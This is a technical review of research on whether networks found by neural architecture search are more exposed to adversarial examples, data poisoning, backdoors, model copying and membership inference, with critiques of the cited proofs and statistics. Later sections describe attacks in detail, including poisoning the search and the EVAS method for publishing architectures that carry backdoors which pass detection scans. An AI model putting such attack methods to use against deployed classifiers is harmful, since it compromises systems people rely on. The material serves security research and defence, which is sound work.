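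Gradient variance measures the noise in training. Each update uses a small batch of images, so its gradient $g$ differs somewhat from the average over the whole dataset. The variance is the expected squared size of that difference:

$$\text{Var}(g) = \mathbb{E}\big[\|g - \mathbb{E}[g]\|^2\big].$$

Both quantities appear in a standard result about gradient descent, which Shu, Wang and Cai (2019), in *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, applied to searched networks. With $N$ updates and a constant learning rate $\gamma$, the expected squared gradient at a randomly chosen update is at most

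$$\frac{2\Delta}{N\gamma} + \gamma L \sigma^2,$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, and $\sigma^2$ is a bound on the gradient variance. A value near zero means that training has almost settled. Suppose that $\Delta = 2$, $N = 1{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.1$. With $L = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the bound is 0.14. Raising $L$ to 4 raises it to 0.44, and cutting $\sigma^2$ to 0.1 instead lowers it to 0.05. A smooth loss and steady gradients therefore both help a network to look good after a short training run.

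### Searches prefer wide, shallow cells

Shu and colleagues studied which architectures benefit from being scored early in training. DARTS changes its architecture scores after a single training step, and AmoebaNet's search trains each candidate for only a few passes through the data. The researchers randomly rewired the published DARTS cell, keeping its operations but letting each one read from a different earlier node. They trained the original and rewired versions on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

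The original cell learned fastest and most steadily. One rewired version failed to converge on either dataset at ten times the usual learning rate, but the versions differed much less at a tenth of the usual rate. The original also had the smoothest loss and the lowest gradient variance around its final weights. Tests of other searched cells gave consistent results.

The original stood out for its shape. The depth of a cell is the number of connections on the longest path from an input node to the output node. Its width is the total width of the intermediate nodes that read from the inputs, but a node that also reads from other intermediate nodes counts only in part. A DARTS cell has four intermediate nodes, and each keeps two incoming connections, so there are 1 × 3 × 6 × 10 = 180 ways to wire it. In exactly one, all four nodes read only from the inputs, which gives the smallest depth, 2,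 and the largest width, 4. The maximum depth is 5, and 24 wirings have it.

Pang and colleagues measured the cells of nine searched networks in the same way, taking the width of one intermediate node as the unit.

| Searched network | Cell depth | Cell width | Skip connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENAS | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| NASNet | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| PC-DARTS | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| SNAS | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| DARTS | 3 | 3 | 3 |
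| SGAS | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| AmoebaNet | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| DrNAS | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| P-DARTS | 4 | 2 | 2 |

PC-DARTS and SNAS both arrived at the single widest and shallowest wiring, which would be unlikely if their searches had no preference for it. But DrNAS and P-DARTS have deep, narrow cells and are in the same vulnerable group. Cell shape also doesn't explain the differences within the DARTS family. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Devaguptapu and colleagues, accuracy under PGD was 9.8% for PC-DARTS, 9.3% for P-DARTS and 7.1% for DARTS, even though the DARTS cell is between the other two in depth. The number of skip connections does match this order, but with only three networks, a match would happen by chance one time in six.

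Shu and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why wide cells learn faster, for simplified cells made only of linear operations. In the widest cell, node $i$ computes $W_i x$ directly from the input $x$. In the narrowest cell, the nodes form a chain, so node $i$ computes $W_i W_{i-1} \cdots W_1 x$. The effect of changing $W_i$ then depends on all the matrices before it, and the curvature bound for $W_i$ is multiplied by the product of their largest eigenvalues. If each of these eigenvalues is 1.5, the bound for the fourth node is 1.5³ ≈ 3.4 times as large as in the wide cell, and the bound on its gradient variance is about 46 times as large. But if each is 0.5, both bounds are smaller in the chain, so the theory explains the advantage of wide cells only when the eigenvalues are mostly above 1.

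Fast learning did not reliably lead to better accuracy. Shu and colleagues compared four of the searched cells and AmoebaNet's with 13 random rewirings each, and every cell except AmoebaNet's had at least one rewiring that was more accurate. They also rewired five searched cells into the widest and shallowest form. This lowered the error of all five on CIFAR-100, but raised it for four of the five on CIFAR-10 and for all five on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. So a search can select for speed without gaining accuracy. The study did not include any attacks, so it provides no direct evidence about robustness.

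### From the weights to the image

An attacker changes the image rather than the weights, so Pang and colleagues need to show that a loss that is smooth in the weights is also smooth in the image. According to their theorem, if the loss has curvature bound $L$ in the weights and each layer's weight matrix is normalised, then its curvature bound in the input is $L/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so the bound for the input would be about 55 times smaller than the one for the weights.

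The proof doesn't work. It uses $L$ to limit the size of the gradient, but the assumption limits only how quickly the gradient changes. A straight slope has no curvature but can be as steep as you like. The proof also relies on the absolute values in a normalised row of weights adding up to at most $1/\sqrt{n}$. Normalisation makes the squares add up to 1, so the absolute values add up to at least 1. For example, the absolute values of the weights 0.71 and −0.71 add up to 1.42, twice the supposed limit of 0.71. Pang and colleagues repeat the proof in the conference version of their paper.

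There is a sound connection between weights and inputs, but it concerns the size of gradients. A network's first layer multiplies the input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, and everything afterwards depends only on the product $Wx$. A change to $x$ and a suitable change to $W$ can therefore have the same effect. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) uses this to derive

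$$\|\nabla_x f\|_2 \le \frac{\|W\|_2}{\|x\|_2}\,\|\nabla_W f\|_F,$$

where $f$ is the network's output. If the output hardly reacts to small changes in the first-layer weights, it can't react strongly to small changes in the image, unless $W$ is large or $x$ is small. This would make a flat network *harder* to attack. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021) starts from the same multiplication and presents flatness in the weights as a source of adversarial robustness.

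Flatness is also hard to compare across architectures because the number of weights affects it. *Input and Weight Space Smoothing for Semi-supervised Learning* (2018) compares three networks that had the same decision boundary and responded identically to changes in the input, but had different numbers of weights. The larger networks were less sensitive to changes in their weights. A flatter loss in the weights may therefore result from a network's size, without indicating how the network responds to altered images.

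Pang and colleagues also measured smoothness directly. They moved the trained weights along two random directions and drew a contour map of the loss, then did the same for the input image. DARTS and ENAS had flatter maps than ResNet and DenseNet in both cases. The image maps are more relevant evidence because they don't depend on the theorem. But attackers don't choose directions at random, and the loss tends to curve more along the direction they choose, so these maps can miss that curvature.

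The measurements of gradient variance are more striking but less relevant to attacks. Before training, the searched networks had a gradient variance more than 100 times smaller than the hand-designed ones. Theirs then grew during training, while that of the hand-designed networks stayed about the same. This fits the claim that searched networks learn fast at first, but attacks target the trained network, where the difference is smaller. The variance also describes how weight gradients differ between training images, whereas PGD computes the gradient of one image's loss with respect to that image. PGD computes this gradient exactly, so there is no sampling noise to reduce. NES, which uses only output probabilities, does have to estimate its gradient, but the noise in its estimate comes from the random patterns it adds to the image.

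### Skip connections and short paths

Pang and colleagues also blame skip connections. Five of the nine searched cells in the table above have more than one. *Theory-Inspired Path-Regularized Differential Network Architecture Search* (2020) independently supports the idea that gradient-based searches overuse skip connections. It argues that such a search can easily turn a deep cell into a shallow one, by connecting intermediate nodes to the inputs through skip connections and cutting the links between neighbouring nodes. Gradient descent favours shallow cells because they often have smoother losses and train faster. The paper proposes penalising skip connections more heavily than other operations and separately correcting for the advantage of shallow cells.

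This seems to conflict with a finding by Shu and colleagues. When they kept the wiring of a searched cell but replaced its operations with random ones, the network learned at nearly the same speed. Both findings may be true, because they concern different stages. Inside the supernet, each connection divides its weight among several operations, and a skip connection can get the largest share even if it makes little difference to how fast the finished network trains. If so, a preference for networks that learn quickly doesn't fully explain why searched cells contain so many skip connections.

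The link between skip connections and attacks comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*. A block in a ResNet adds its input to the result of a few convolutions, so its output is $z + f(z)$. During an attack the gradient passes back through every block, and for $K$ blocks it contains the product

$$\prod_{i=1}^{K}\left(1 + \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_{i-1}}\right).$$

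The 1 stands for the skip connection, and the other term for the convolutions. Wu and colleagues multiplied every convolution term by a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that a larger share of the gradient came through the skip connections. Three blocks contain eight paths from end to end. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the gradient keeps its full strength along the path that skips every convolution and is cut to an eighth along the path through all three sets.

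The modified gradient made adversarial examples transfer much better to other networks. Wu and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers using ten-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 16/255, then tested the altered images on Inception V3, a hand-designed network. Images made on ResNet-152 fooled Inception V3 26.6% of the time with the ordinary gradient and 44.8% with the modified one. For images made on DenseNet-201, the rate rose from 36.0% to 65.5%. Within each family, networks with more skip connections tended to produce examples that transferred better.

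This evidence concerns using a network to attack other networks, so it is weaker evidence that skip connections make a network itself easier to fool. Wu and colleagues do report that when they let the gradient flow through only one route at a time in the last blocks of ResNet-18, attacks on ResNet-18 itself weakened more if they removed the skip connection than if they removed the convolutions. However, the presence of skip connections alone can't explain the gap, because ResNets and DenseNets, whose designs are built around them, resisted attack better than the searched networks, and DENSER, the evolved network without any, lost all its accuracy after ten attack steps.

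Short paths may be the more general factor. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*, extended the method to networks without skip connections, including some found by NAS, as long as their paths differ in length. Their version weakens a path's gradient more when the path contains more operations, and it made attacks transfer better in almost all their tests. A wide, shallow cell has many short paths whatever its operations are, so it could help an attacker in the same way as skip connections.

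### Changing the DARTS cell

Pang and colleagues tested both suspected causes by changing the DARTS cell. The first variant increases the cell's depth to 5, the second replaces its skip connections with 3-by-3 convolutions, and the third does both. They trained the original network and the three variants in the same way, then used the same PGD attack on CIFAR-10 as in the main comparison, with the same easy and hard targets.

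| Network | Attack success, easy target | Attack success, hard target |
|---|---|---|
| Original DARTS | 100.0% | 86.7% |
| Deeper cell | 88.3% | 72.7% |
| No skip connections | 93.0% | 75.0% |
| Deeper cell and no skip connections | 82.0% | 65.6% |

This is the best evidence for the explanation, because the four networks are nearly the same apart from the suspected causes. Making the cell deeper cut the attack's success rate by 12 to 14 percentage points, and removing the skip connections cut it by 7 to 12. Doing both cut it by 18 points for the easy target and 21 for the hard one, so the two effects are partly independent. The differences are too large to come from the choice of test images.

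Still, a convolution has weights and a skip connection has none, so replacing a skip connection with a convolution also makes the network larger. Devaguptapu and colleagues found that robustness rose with the number of parameters in most of the network families they tested, although those tests used ImageNet. The table also omits clean accuracies, and Pang and colleagues warn that the changes can reduce accuracy and slow the search. They report only one result per design, with no repeated training runs to show how much the results vary by chance.

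The attack was also short, so a deeper cell without skip connections may only slow it down. After seven steps, the attacker still reached the hardest possible target for two thirds of the images.

It isn't clear how Pang and colleagues got the deeper cell. They mention two ways: rewiring an existing cell, or training the weights for longer before each change to the architecture, such as five steps instead of one. If they used the longer training, the result would support the whole argument, because a less hasty search would have produced a more robust network. If they rewired the cell by hand, the experiment shows that cell shape matters but doesn't explain why the search chose the shape it did.

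### Does smoothness help the attacker or the defender?

A smooth loss is a weakness according to this explanation, but some robustness researchers consider it a strength. For example, *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes AdvRush, a search method that favours candidates with a smoother loss around the input to make them more robust. A short calculation shows how both views can seem plausible.

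Suppose that the loss has a gradient of size $g$ at the original image and a curvature bound $L$ around it. An attacker who may move the image by a distance of at most $r$ can raise the loss by at most

$$gr + \tfrac{1}{2}Lr^2.$$

The first term comes from the slope and the second from the curvature. For $r = 0.5$ and $L = 1$, the limit is 2 + 0.125 = 2.125 if $g = 4$, and 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375 if $g = 0.5$. Both losses are equally smooth, but the attacker can do far more damage on the steeper one, so smoothness alone doesn't determine how vulnerable a network is.

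A rougher network can even be safer. With $g = 0.5$ and $L = 8$, the attacker can raise the loss by at most 1.25. On the smooth, steep loss, a single step along the gradient raises it by at least 2 − 0.125 = 1.875. Judging which network is easier to attack therefore requires the size of the input gradient as well as the curvature, and Pang and colleagues do not report the gradient size separately.

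Their argument makes more sense as an explanation of how *quickly* an attack works. If the gradient hardly changes, each step of PGD builds on the previous one, while on a rough loss the attacker must keep changing direction. That would matter most in short attacks like theirs. It would also fit the findings that the gap between searched and hand-designed networks narrows as the budget grows, and that 50 steps reduce the accuracy of both kinds to zero (Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes). On this reading, the hand-designed networks have no fewer adversarial examples but take longer to attack, much like a network with mildly masked gradients.

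The FGSM results are hard to reconcile even with this narrower version. If the loss were perfectly linear within the budget, its gradient would be the same everywhere, and FGSM and PGD would produce the same altered image. So the smoother the loss, the closer the accuracies under the two attacks should be. The CIFAR-10 figures from Devaguptapu and colleagues show the reverse. Accuracy under PGD is 27 to 32 percentage points lower than under FGSM for the five hand-designed networks, and 49 to 55 points lower for the five searched ones.

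The difficulty remains even though those tests probably applied the budget incorrectly. That error would have made the real budget smaller, and a smooth loss is closer to a straight line over a shorter distance, so FGSM should have worked better. Masking could partly explain the results, since a very confident network may have almost no gradient at the original image. FGSM would then fail, and a random start would help, as it did against DARTS. But masking would conflict with the explanation, which requires the gradient at the original image to be a good guide for the attacker.

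The results might conflict because the networks differed. Devaguptapu and colleagues used published weights where they could, whereas Pang and colleagues trained every network with the same recipe and reported no FGSM results. One could test this with little compute by running both attacks on the networks with matched training and recording the size and direction of the gradient at every step.

Recent work on adversarial training also speaks against a simple rule in either direction. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied the activation function, the nonlinear function that a network applies after each layer. One of their choices was

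$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln(1 + e^{\alpha x}),$$

which bends more sharply at zero as $\alpha$ increases and has a maximum second derivative of $\alpha/4$. They trained ResNet-18 and a wide ResNet and tested them with AutoAttack at 8/255. Robust accuracy was highest when the maximum second derivative was between about 4 and 10, and it fell on either side. Yu and colleagues suggest that too little curvature limits what the network can represent, while too much makes the loss sharper in the weights and harms robustness on new images.

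The same pattern appeared with three kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, although the researchers trained each setting only once. These results can't settle the question for standard training. But if smoothness always helped attackers, robustness should have kept rising with curvature.

### The search or the search space?

According to the fast-learning explanation, the search space includes robust designs, but the search misses them because it scores designs too quickly. Alternatively, most designs in the search space could be easy to attack, in which case even a search that always found the most accurate design would return a vulnerable network.

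Devaguptapu and colleagues tried to separate the two by building networks from random cells in the DARTS search space. They trained four of these networks with the standard DARTS procedure and attacked them with ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10. They also built ensembles by training several small networks of random cells, with 20 cells in total, and used a small extra network to combine their outputs.

| Network on CIFAR-10 | Parameters (millions) | Clean | PGD, 10 steps |
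|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 3.35 | 97.03% | 7.09% |
| P-DARTS | 3.43 | 97.12% | 9.31% |
| PC-DARTS | 3.63 | 97.05% | 9.84% |
| Random cells, four runs | 2.73 ± 0.49 | 95.57 ± 0.40% | 14.47 ± 4.70% |
| Ensembles of random cells, four runs | 2.74 ± 0.41 | 93.77 ± 0.39% | 21.68 ± 0.35% |

The random cells had fewer parameters than the searched ones but kept 14.5% accuracy on average, compared with 7% to 10%. Devaguptapu and colleagues conclude that the search space is not the source of the vulnerability and that better search algorithms could find robust networks in it.

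The study's figures support only part of this. Its five hand-designed networks averaged 23.6% under PGD, and the three searched networks in the table averaged 8.7%. Random cells close about 6 points of this 15-point gap. The other 9 points remain without any search, so they must come from something that random and searched cells share. It could be the permitted operations, the fixed outline of 20 stacked cells or the DARTS training recipe, which the hand-designed networks did not use.

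Even the 6-point difference is uncertain. If the ± figure is a standard deviation, then with only four runs the true average for random cells could be anywhere between about 7% and 22%, a range that just includes DARTS. The random networks were also 1.5 points less accurate on clean images, so they may be more robust partly because they fit the data less closely. The differences in clean accuracy and training are larger for the ensembles. Each member trained for only part of the usual 600 passes through the data, and clean accuracy fell to 93.8%. ResNet-18, a single network with nearly the same clean accuracy (93.5%), was more accurate under PGD, at 24.3%.

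The comparison by Pang and colleagues hints that the search does matter. One of their ten "searched" networks was drawn at random from the search space, so it had not been selected for fast learning. They describe it as an exception to the group's otherwise fairly consistent results, and infer that the weakness probably comes from the particular architectures that searches pick. A single random network is weak evidence, though, because the four random networks that Devaguptapu and colleagues tested varied widely under PGD.

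## Are these networks also more exposed to poisoned data, backdoors and theft?

Pang and colleagues tested their ten searched and seven hand-designed networks against four other threats. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts part of the training data to make the trained network worse. In a backdoor attack, an attacker makes a network assign a chosen class to any image that contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. Model copying means querying someone else's network and training an imitation on its outputs. Membership inference means working out whether a particular example was in the training data, which matters when the data include records such as patients' files.

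They concluded that searched networks are more vulnerable to poisoning, backdoors, copying and membership inference. The differences are modest for poisoning and copying and very small for backdoors. Another group found the opposite for membership inference.

### Wrong labels, triggers and copies

To test poisoning, Pang and colleagues assigned random labels to up to 40% of the training images and measured how much accuracy each network lost. The searched networks lost more on average, and the gap widened as the share of wrong labels grew. With 20% of the labels corrupted on CIFAR-100, they lost about 4 percentage points more than the hand-designed networks. For CIFAR-10, the instructions published with the study's code on PyPI, the Python software repository, list an expected gap of about 5 points. The instructions describe the loss as "lower" for searched networks, but this is probably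 a mistake, since the same page describes these networks as more vulnerable to poisoning.

Random relabelling is a mild attack because it resembles ordinary labelling mistakes, whereas a determined attacker would choose which images to corrupt and how. The result therefore mainly shows how well the networks tolerate bad labels. The figures are also group averages, so they don't show whether every searched network did worse.

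For backdoors, the researchers used an attack that adjusts the trigger and the network's weights together, so the attacker must be able to retrain the network. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked almost every time on most searched networks, and those networks lost less than 3 percentage points of accuracy on clean images. The hand-designed networks were nearly as easy to compromise. The code's instructions give an expected success rate only about 2 points higher for searched networks than for hand-designed ones, and an expected loss of clean accuracy about 1 point lower, each give or take a point.

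The copying results are more consistent. In one test on CIFAR-10, the attacker could make 8,000 queries and did not know the victim's architecture. The score is the cross-entropy between the victim's predictions and the copy's, so a lower score means a closer copy.

| Victim | Copy is a ResNet | Copy is a DenseNet | Copy is a DARTS network | Copy is an ENAS network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 1.29 | 1.51 | 1.38 | 1.46 |
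| DenseNet | 1.29 | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1.38 |
| DARTS | 1.27 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| ENAS | 1.26 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.15 |

Both victim networks found by search were easier to copy than both hand-designed ones, whatever architecture the attacker used, although all four scores were within 0.03 of each other when the copy was a ResNet. None of the copies is very good. If the victim is completely sure of its answer, a score of 1.05 means that the copy typically gives that answer a probability of 35%, and a score of 1.51 means 22%.

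Cross-entropy is also an awkward measure here because it includes the victim's own uncertainty. If a victim gives one class 90% and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine, even a perfect copy would score 0.54 rather than 0. If searched networks are more confident, they will therefore look easier to copy than they are. The share of test images on which victim and copy agree would avoid this problem, but Pang and colleagues do not report it.

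### Two studies of membership inference disagree

In the membership test, the attacker saw only the class that a network predicted. Pang and colleagues used 2,000 images, half of them from the training data. They scored the attack by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training image as more likely to be from the training data than a random other image. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On CIFAR-100, attacks on the hand-designed networks scored close to 0.5, and attacks on the searched networks averaged more than 0.05 higher.

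Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Privacy Risks of Cell-Based NAS Architectures*, found the reverse. They compared ten searched networks with ten hand-designed ones on four datasets, giving the attacker five levels of knowledge, and the searched networks usually leaked less. In one CIFAR-10 setting, where the attacker saw the class probabilities and had separate data for practice, nine of the ten searched networks resisted the attack better than every hand-designed one.

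Huang and colleagues attribute the conflict to the earlier study's published code, which picks images the network classifies with high confidence. This is a serious objection to the earlier result, because such images may not be typical of either the training or the test data.

Their own comparison has a different weakness. To give the attacker separate data, they split each dataset into four parts and trained every network on only one. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 54% to 81%, whereas all the networks in the earlier study reached at least 95%. Five of the searched networks had not fully learned their training images. For example, one DARTS network classified about 80% of them correctly and ENAS about 66%, while all ten hand-designed networks reached practically 100%. Membership attacks work poorly on networks that haven't memorised their training data, so the low leakage from these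 five may reflect unfinished training more than architecture.

The other five searched networks did fit their training images. Their accuracy was 19 to 24 points higher on those images than on test images, compared with 22 to 46 points for the hand-designed networks. This gap is the usual source of membership leaks, so searched networks probably have some real advantage under these conditions, though VGG and DenseNet nearly match them.

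The two groups agree more about cell shape. Huang and colleagues found that deeper networks leak less and wider ones leak more. They also attacked 2,678 of the most accurate architectures in a large collection from the DARTS search space, with AUCs from 0.73 to 0.88, and used the results to work out which connections help or hinder the attack. They then changed up to four connections in ten of the networks, mostly favouring average pooling over convolutions. They made these changes only in the cells that shrink the feature map. The mean AUC fell from 0.814 to 0.786, and test accuracy rose slightly, from 78.7% to 79.6%. The fact that a search produced a network is therefore a poor guide to how much it leaks.

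### Can one cause explain all of this?

Pang and colleagues attribute the greater exposure to a smooth loss and low gradient variance, the same two properties they blame for vulnerability to adversarial examples. A smoother function is easier to copy from a limited number of its outputs. A membership attacker who sees only predicted classes has to estimate how far an image lies from the decision boundary, and steadier gradients make that estimate more accurate. A network that learns easily will also fit wrong labels closely. Backdoors combine altered images with altered training, so both properties should make them more effective, though the paper does not analyze backdoors separately.

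For poisoning, the argument relies on a bound on how far training ends from the best loss:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta) - \ell(\theta^*)] \le \frac{\|\theta_0 - \theta^*\|^2 + \sigma^2 \sum_t \gamma_t^2}{\sum_t (2\gamma_t - L\gamma_t^2)}.$$

Here $\theta_0$ and $\theta^*$ are the starting and best weights, $\gamma_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$, and $\sigma^2$ and $L$ again bound the gradient variance and the curvature. Lowering $\sigma^2$ or $L$ lowers the bound, so the network should fit its data better, including the wrong labels.

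But this bound holds only for convex losses, in which every downhill path leads to the lowest point, and the paper's version omits that condition. The losses of deep networks are not convex. If training started at a flat spot high above the minimum, the gradient would be zero and the weights would never move, so the loss would stay high while the right-hand side shrank towards zero with more steps. The related bound that Shu and colleagues used covers non-convex losses, but it limits only the size of the gradient, which doesn't show how well the network fits its data.

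Better evidence comes from the three modified DARTS cells, which Pang and colleagues also tested against these threats on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Backdoor success | Clean accuracy lost to the backdoor | Membership AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DARTS | 99.9% | 2.7 points | 0.562 |
| Deeper cell | 90.4% | 4.6 points | 0.534 |
| No skip connections | 98.8% | 3.0 points | 0.531 |
| Deeper cell and no skip connections | 84.2% | 4.6 points | 0.527 |

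Depth made backdoors noticeably harder to plant, while removing the skip connections on its own had almost no effect. Depth also made the networks harder to copy, raising the copy's cross-entropy by about 0.5 according to the instructions on PyPI. The membership differences are less certain. With 1,000 images from each group, chance alone moves an AUC by about 0.013, so the three modified cells are indistinguishable and their advantage over the original may be partly due to chance.

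Deepening the cells according to the same instructions, however, increases the accuracy loss from poisoning by about 7 points, which is more than the average gap between searched and hand-designed networks. A designer who deepens the cell to resist adversarial examples therefore gets a network that is more vulnerable to bad labels.

This is also a problem for the single-cause explanation. If fast learners suffer because they fit wrong labels too well, a cell that learns more slowly should suffer less. Pang and colleagues reply that deeper cells also have more trouble fitting the correct labels. That may be true, but then slow learning can either reduce or increase the damage, and the explanation doesn't predict which. Short training may also have put slow learners at a disadvantage, since the poisoning tests are listed with 50 passes through the data, compared with 600 in the main comparison.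 Repeating the test with longer training would show whether the conflict between the remedies is real.

One could make resistance part of the search objective instead of changing cells by hand. *Mithridates* (2023) proposes this for backdoors. It measures how readily a network learns a simple planted task from poisoned data, then looks for training settings that prevent this learning. But it offers only a toy example for architecture search.

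### Corrupting the search itself

The attacks discussed so far target a network whose architecture is already fixed, but an attacker could also corrupt the data that the search uses to choose the architecture. The victim might then end up with a poor design even after training the chosen network on clean images. *Poisoning the Search Space in Neural Architecture Search* (2021) considers a related case, in which the attacker tampers with the set of architectures that the search can choose from.

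In *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off*, Coalson, Wang and colleagues (2025) used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to test four search algorithms with different approaches, each against four poisoning attacks, including one tailored to architecture search. The resulting architectures lost little accuracy even when the attacker could corrupt a large share of the data.

A 2024 version of the paper, which covers only DARTS, helps to explain why. Coalson and colleagues first reversed the search to find the worst architecture instead of the best. On CIFAR-10, ordinary DARTS reached 97.20% accuracy, random architectures from the same search space 96.88%, and the deliberately bad ones 93.46%. The worst cell consisted almost entirely of pooling and contained no convolutions. They then tried to push the search towards such cells by altering 1%, 5% or 10% of the training images too slightly for a person to notice,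 while keeping the labels correct. After each search, they trained the chosen architecture from scratch on clean data.

The tailored attack did not make DARTS unusable, even though the attacker knew the algorithm and its search space. Changing labels at random did more harm. Coalson and colleagues point out that the attacker wants the search to choose a cell without convolutions, but such a cell performs badly on the clean images. Those images still make up at least 90% of the data, so the search keeps moving away from such cells.

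DARTS also beats random architectures by only 0.32 points in these figures, so an attack could erase the whole benefit of searching while hardly affecting accuracy. This matters for the 2025 audit, in which Coalson and colleagues found that poisoning can remove much of the few points of accuracy that people run a search to gain.

The audit's comparison of algorithms supports this reading. Searches that train candidates were the most affected, because they rely most on the data. Searches that use training-free proxies were the least affected, but their architectures performed about as well as random picks. Some searches even found better architectures than usual when given MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, instead of the intended images. An algorithm that hardly depends on its data is hard to mislead by poisoning that data. The audit measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether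 a poisoned search returns networks that are easier to fool with adversarial examples.

### Architectures that carry a backdoor

An attacker could also run the search and publish the resulting architecture. Many people reuse published architectures because searching takes a lot of computation. In *Neural Architectural Backdoors*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether such an architecture could carry a backdoor even if the victim trains it from scratch on clean data. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) lists the 2023 conference version as *The Dark Side of AutoML*.

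A method called EVAS searches the small NAS-Bench-201 space for cells that are easy to exploit. It scores untrained candidates by how easily a second network, the trigger generator, could learn to produce triggers for them. The generator makes a different trigger for each image. The researchers trained one architecture found by EVAS, a ResNet-18 and two random architectures on clean CIFAR-10 images, and trained a generator against each. They then retrained each network from new random weights and reused the old generator.

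| Architecture | Clean accuracy | Trigger success | Trigger success after retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by EVAS | 94.26% | 81.51% | 64.57% |
| ResNet-18 | 96.10% | 59.73% | 31.15% |
| Random I | 91.91% | 53.21% | 39.72% |
| Random II | 92.05% | 47.04% | 45.02% |

The EVAS architecture is the easiest to exploit, and most of the weakness remains after retraining. The difference from other networks is smaller on CIFAR-100, where the generator built before retraining still succeeded 49.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 44.4% for ResNet-18. Existing defences did little to stop the attack. A scan of the trained network detected no backdoor, and a filter for suspicious inputs did no better than chance, but both are designed to detect a single trigger that works on many images. Removing rarely used neurons and briefly retraining the network still left the attack with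 a 72.6% success rate on CIFAR-10.

"Backdoor" is a loose term for this attack, which works much like a targeted adversarial attack. A generator network, trained against the finished classifier, produces a separate harmful change for each image. It fooled the ResNet-18 60% of the time, although nobody had tampered with that network. EVAS found an architecture that is unusually prone to a weakness all four networks share. The attack becomes more like a conventional backdoor if the attacker can also poison the data used for later fine-tuning, since poisoning as little as 0.01% of that data could raise the success rate to about 100%.

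It isn't clear what makes the architecture exploitable. Pang and colleagues suspect that certain combinations of convolutions act as shortcuts for recognising triggers. They tested 32 versions of the cell that differ only in whether five of the connections use 1-by-1 or 3-by-3 convolutions. Trigger success was between 48% and 70% for 30 of them, similar to ResNet-18, and reached 80% and 87% for the other two. Changing a single convolution in the most exploitable version lowered trigger success from 87% to 48%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. Such a large drop could mean that the weakness depends on a very specific structure, or that results vary a lot between training runs. Training the same 32 cells repeatedly would distinguish between these explanations.

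## How much does architecture matter when a whole search space is tested?

The result of comparing ten searched networks with seven hand-designed ones depends on which networks the researchers picked. In a small search space, researchers can avoid that choice by training every network the same way and attacking them all. Two groups have done this with NAS-Bench-201, the space in which EVAS looked for exploitable cells. After standard training, the networks differ widely in how well they withstand very small attacks, and searching for accuracy misses more robust designs. After adversarial training, the most accurate networks are very nearly the most robust.

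### Six connections and five operations

Dong and Yang (2020) built the *NAS-Bench-201* search space because published search methods used different search spaces, training recipes and validation data, which made it hard to tell which method was better. The cell has an input node, two intermediate nodes and an output node, and each node connects to all later ones, for six connections in total. Each connection uses one of five operations: a 3-by-3 convolution, a 1-by-1 convolution, average pooling, a skip connection or "zero".

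Many of the 15,625 possible cells are equivalent. For example, if a skip connection leads from the input to the first intermediate node, that node is a copy of the input, so an operation gives the same result whether it reads from the node or from the input. Counting each set of cells made equivalent by skip connections as one leaves 12,751 cells, and also accounting for the "zero" operation leaves 6,466.

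The rest of the network is the same for every design. It has an opening convolution and three groups of five cells, with a fixed ResNet-style block between groups to shrink the feature map. Dong and Yang trained all the designs with one recipe, for 200 passes through the data, and published the results, so a search can look up a design's accuracy instead of training the design. A random search that would otherwise take more than three hours finishes in about a hundredth of a second.

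The space also contains a cell that is essentially a ResNet block. It reached 93.97% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.37% for the best cell. The distinction between searched and hand-designed networks therefore means little here. It is more useful to compare the design a search returns with the most robust design in the space. With results for the whole space, researchers can measure that difference without choosing favourable examples. The result holds only for this space, though, which is tiny compared with the 10¹⁸ architectures of DARTS.

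### Same size, different robustness

Jung and colleagues took the published weights of all 6,466 distinct designs, each trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, for a total of 19,398 networks with standard training. They attacked each network with FGSM, 40-step PGD, 100-step APGD (the self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack) and Square Attack. The perturbation budgets ranged from 0.1/255 to 8/255.

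Larger networks were generally more robust. To remove the effect of size, Jung and colleagues compared the 408 designs with exactly two 3-by-3 convolutions and no 1-by-1 convolutions, which all have the same number of weights. On CIFAR-10, these designs' mean accuracy over all attacks and budgets ranged from 21% to 40%. Rearranging the two convolutions and changing the operations without weights around them can therefore almost double accuracy under attack.

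Part of this range probably has little to do with attacks, because the comparison does not control for clean accuracy. The mean includes attack budgets as small as a tenth of one brightness level, at which a network should keep most of its clean accuracy, so a design that classifies ordinary images badly will also get a low mean.

Most of the 20 most robust designs, out of 408, stack their convolutions, with one leading from the input to the first intermediate node and the other continuing from there. None of the 20 has a convolution directly from the input to the output. This fits the finding by Pang and colleagues that a deeper DARTS cell is harder to attack. However, a skip connection from input to output did no apparent harm as long as the cell also had stacked convolutions, which is evidence against blaming skip connections in general.

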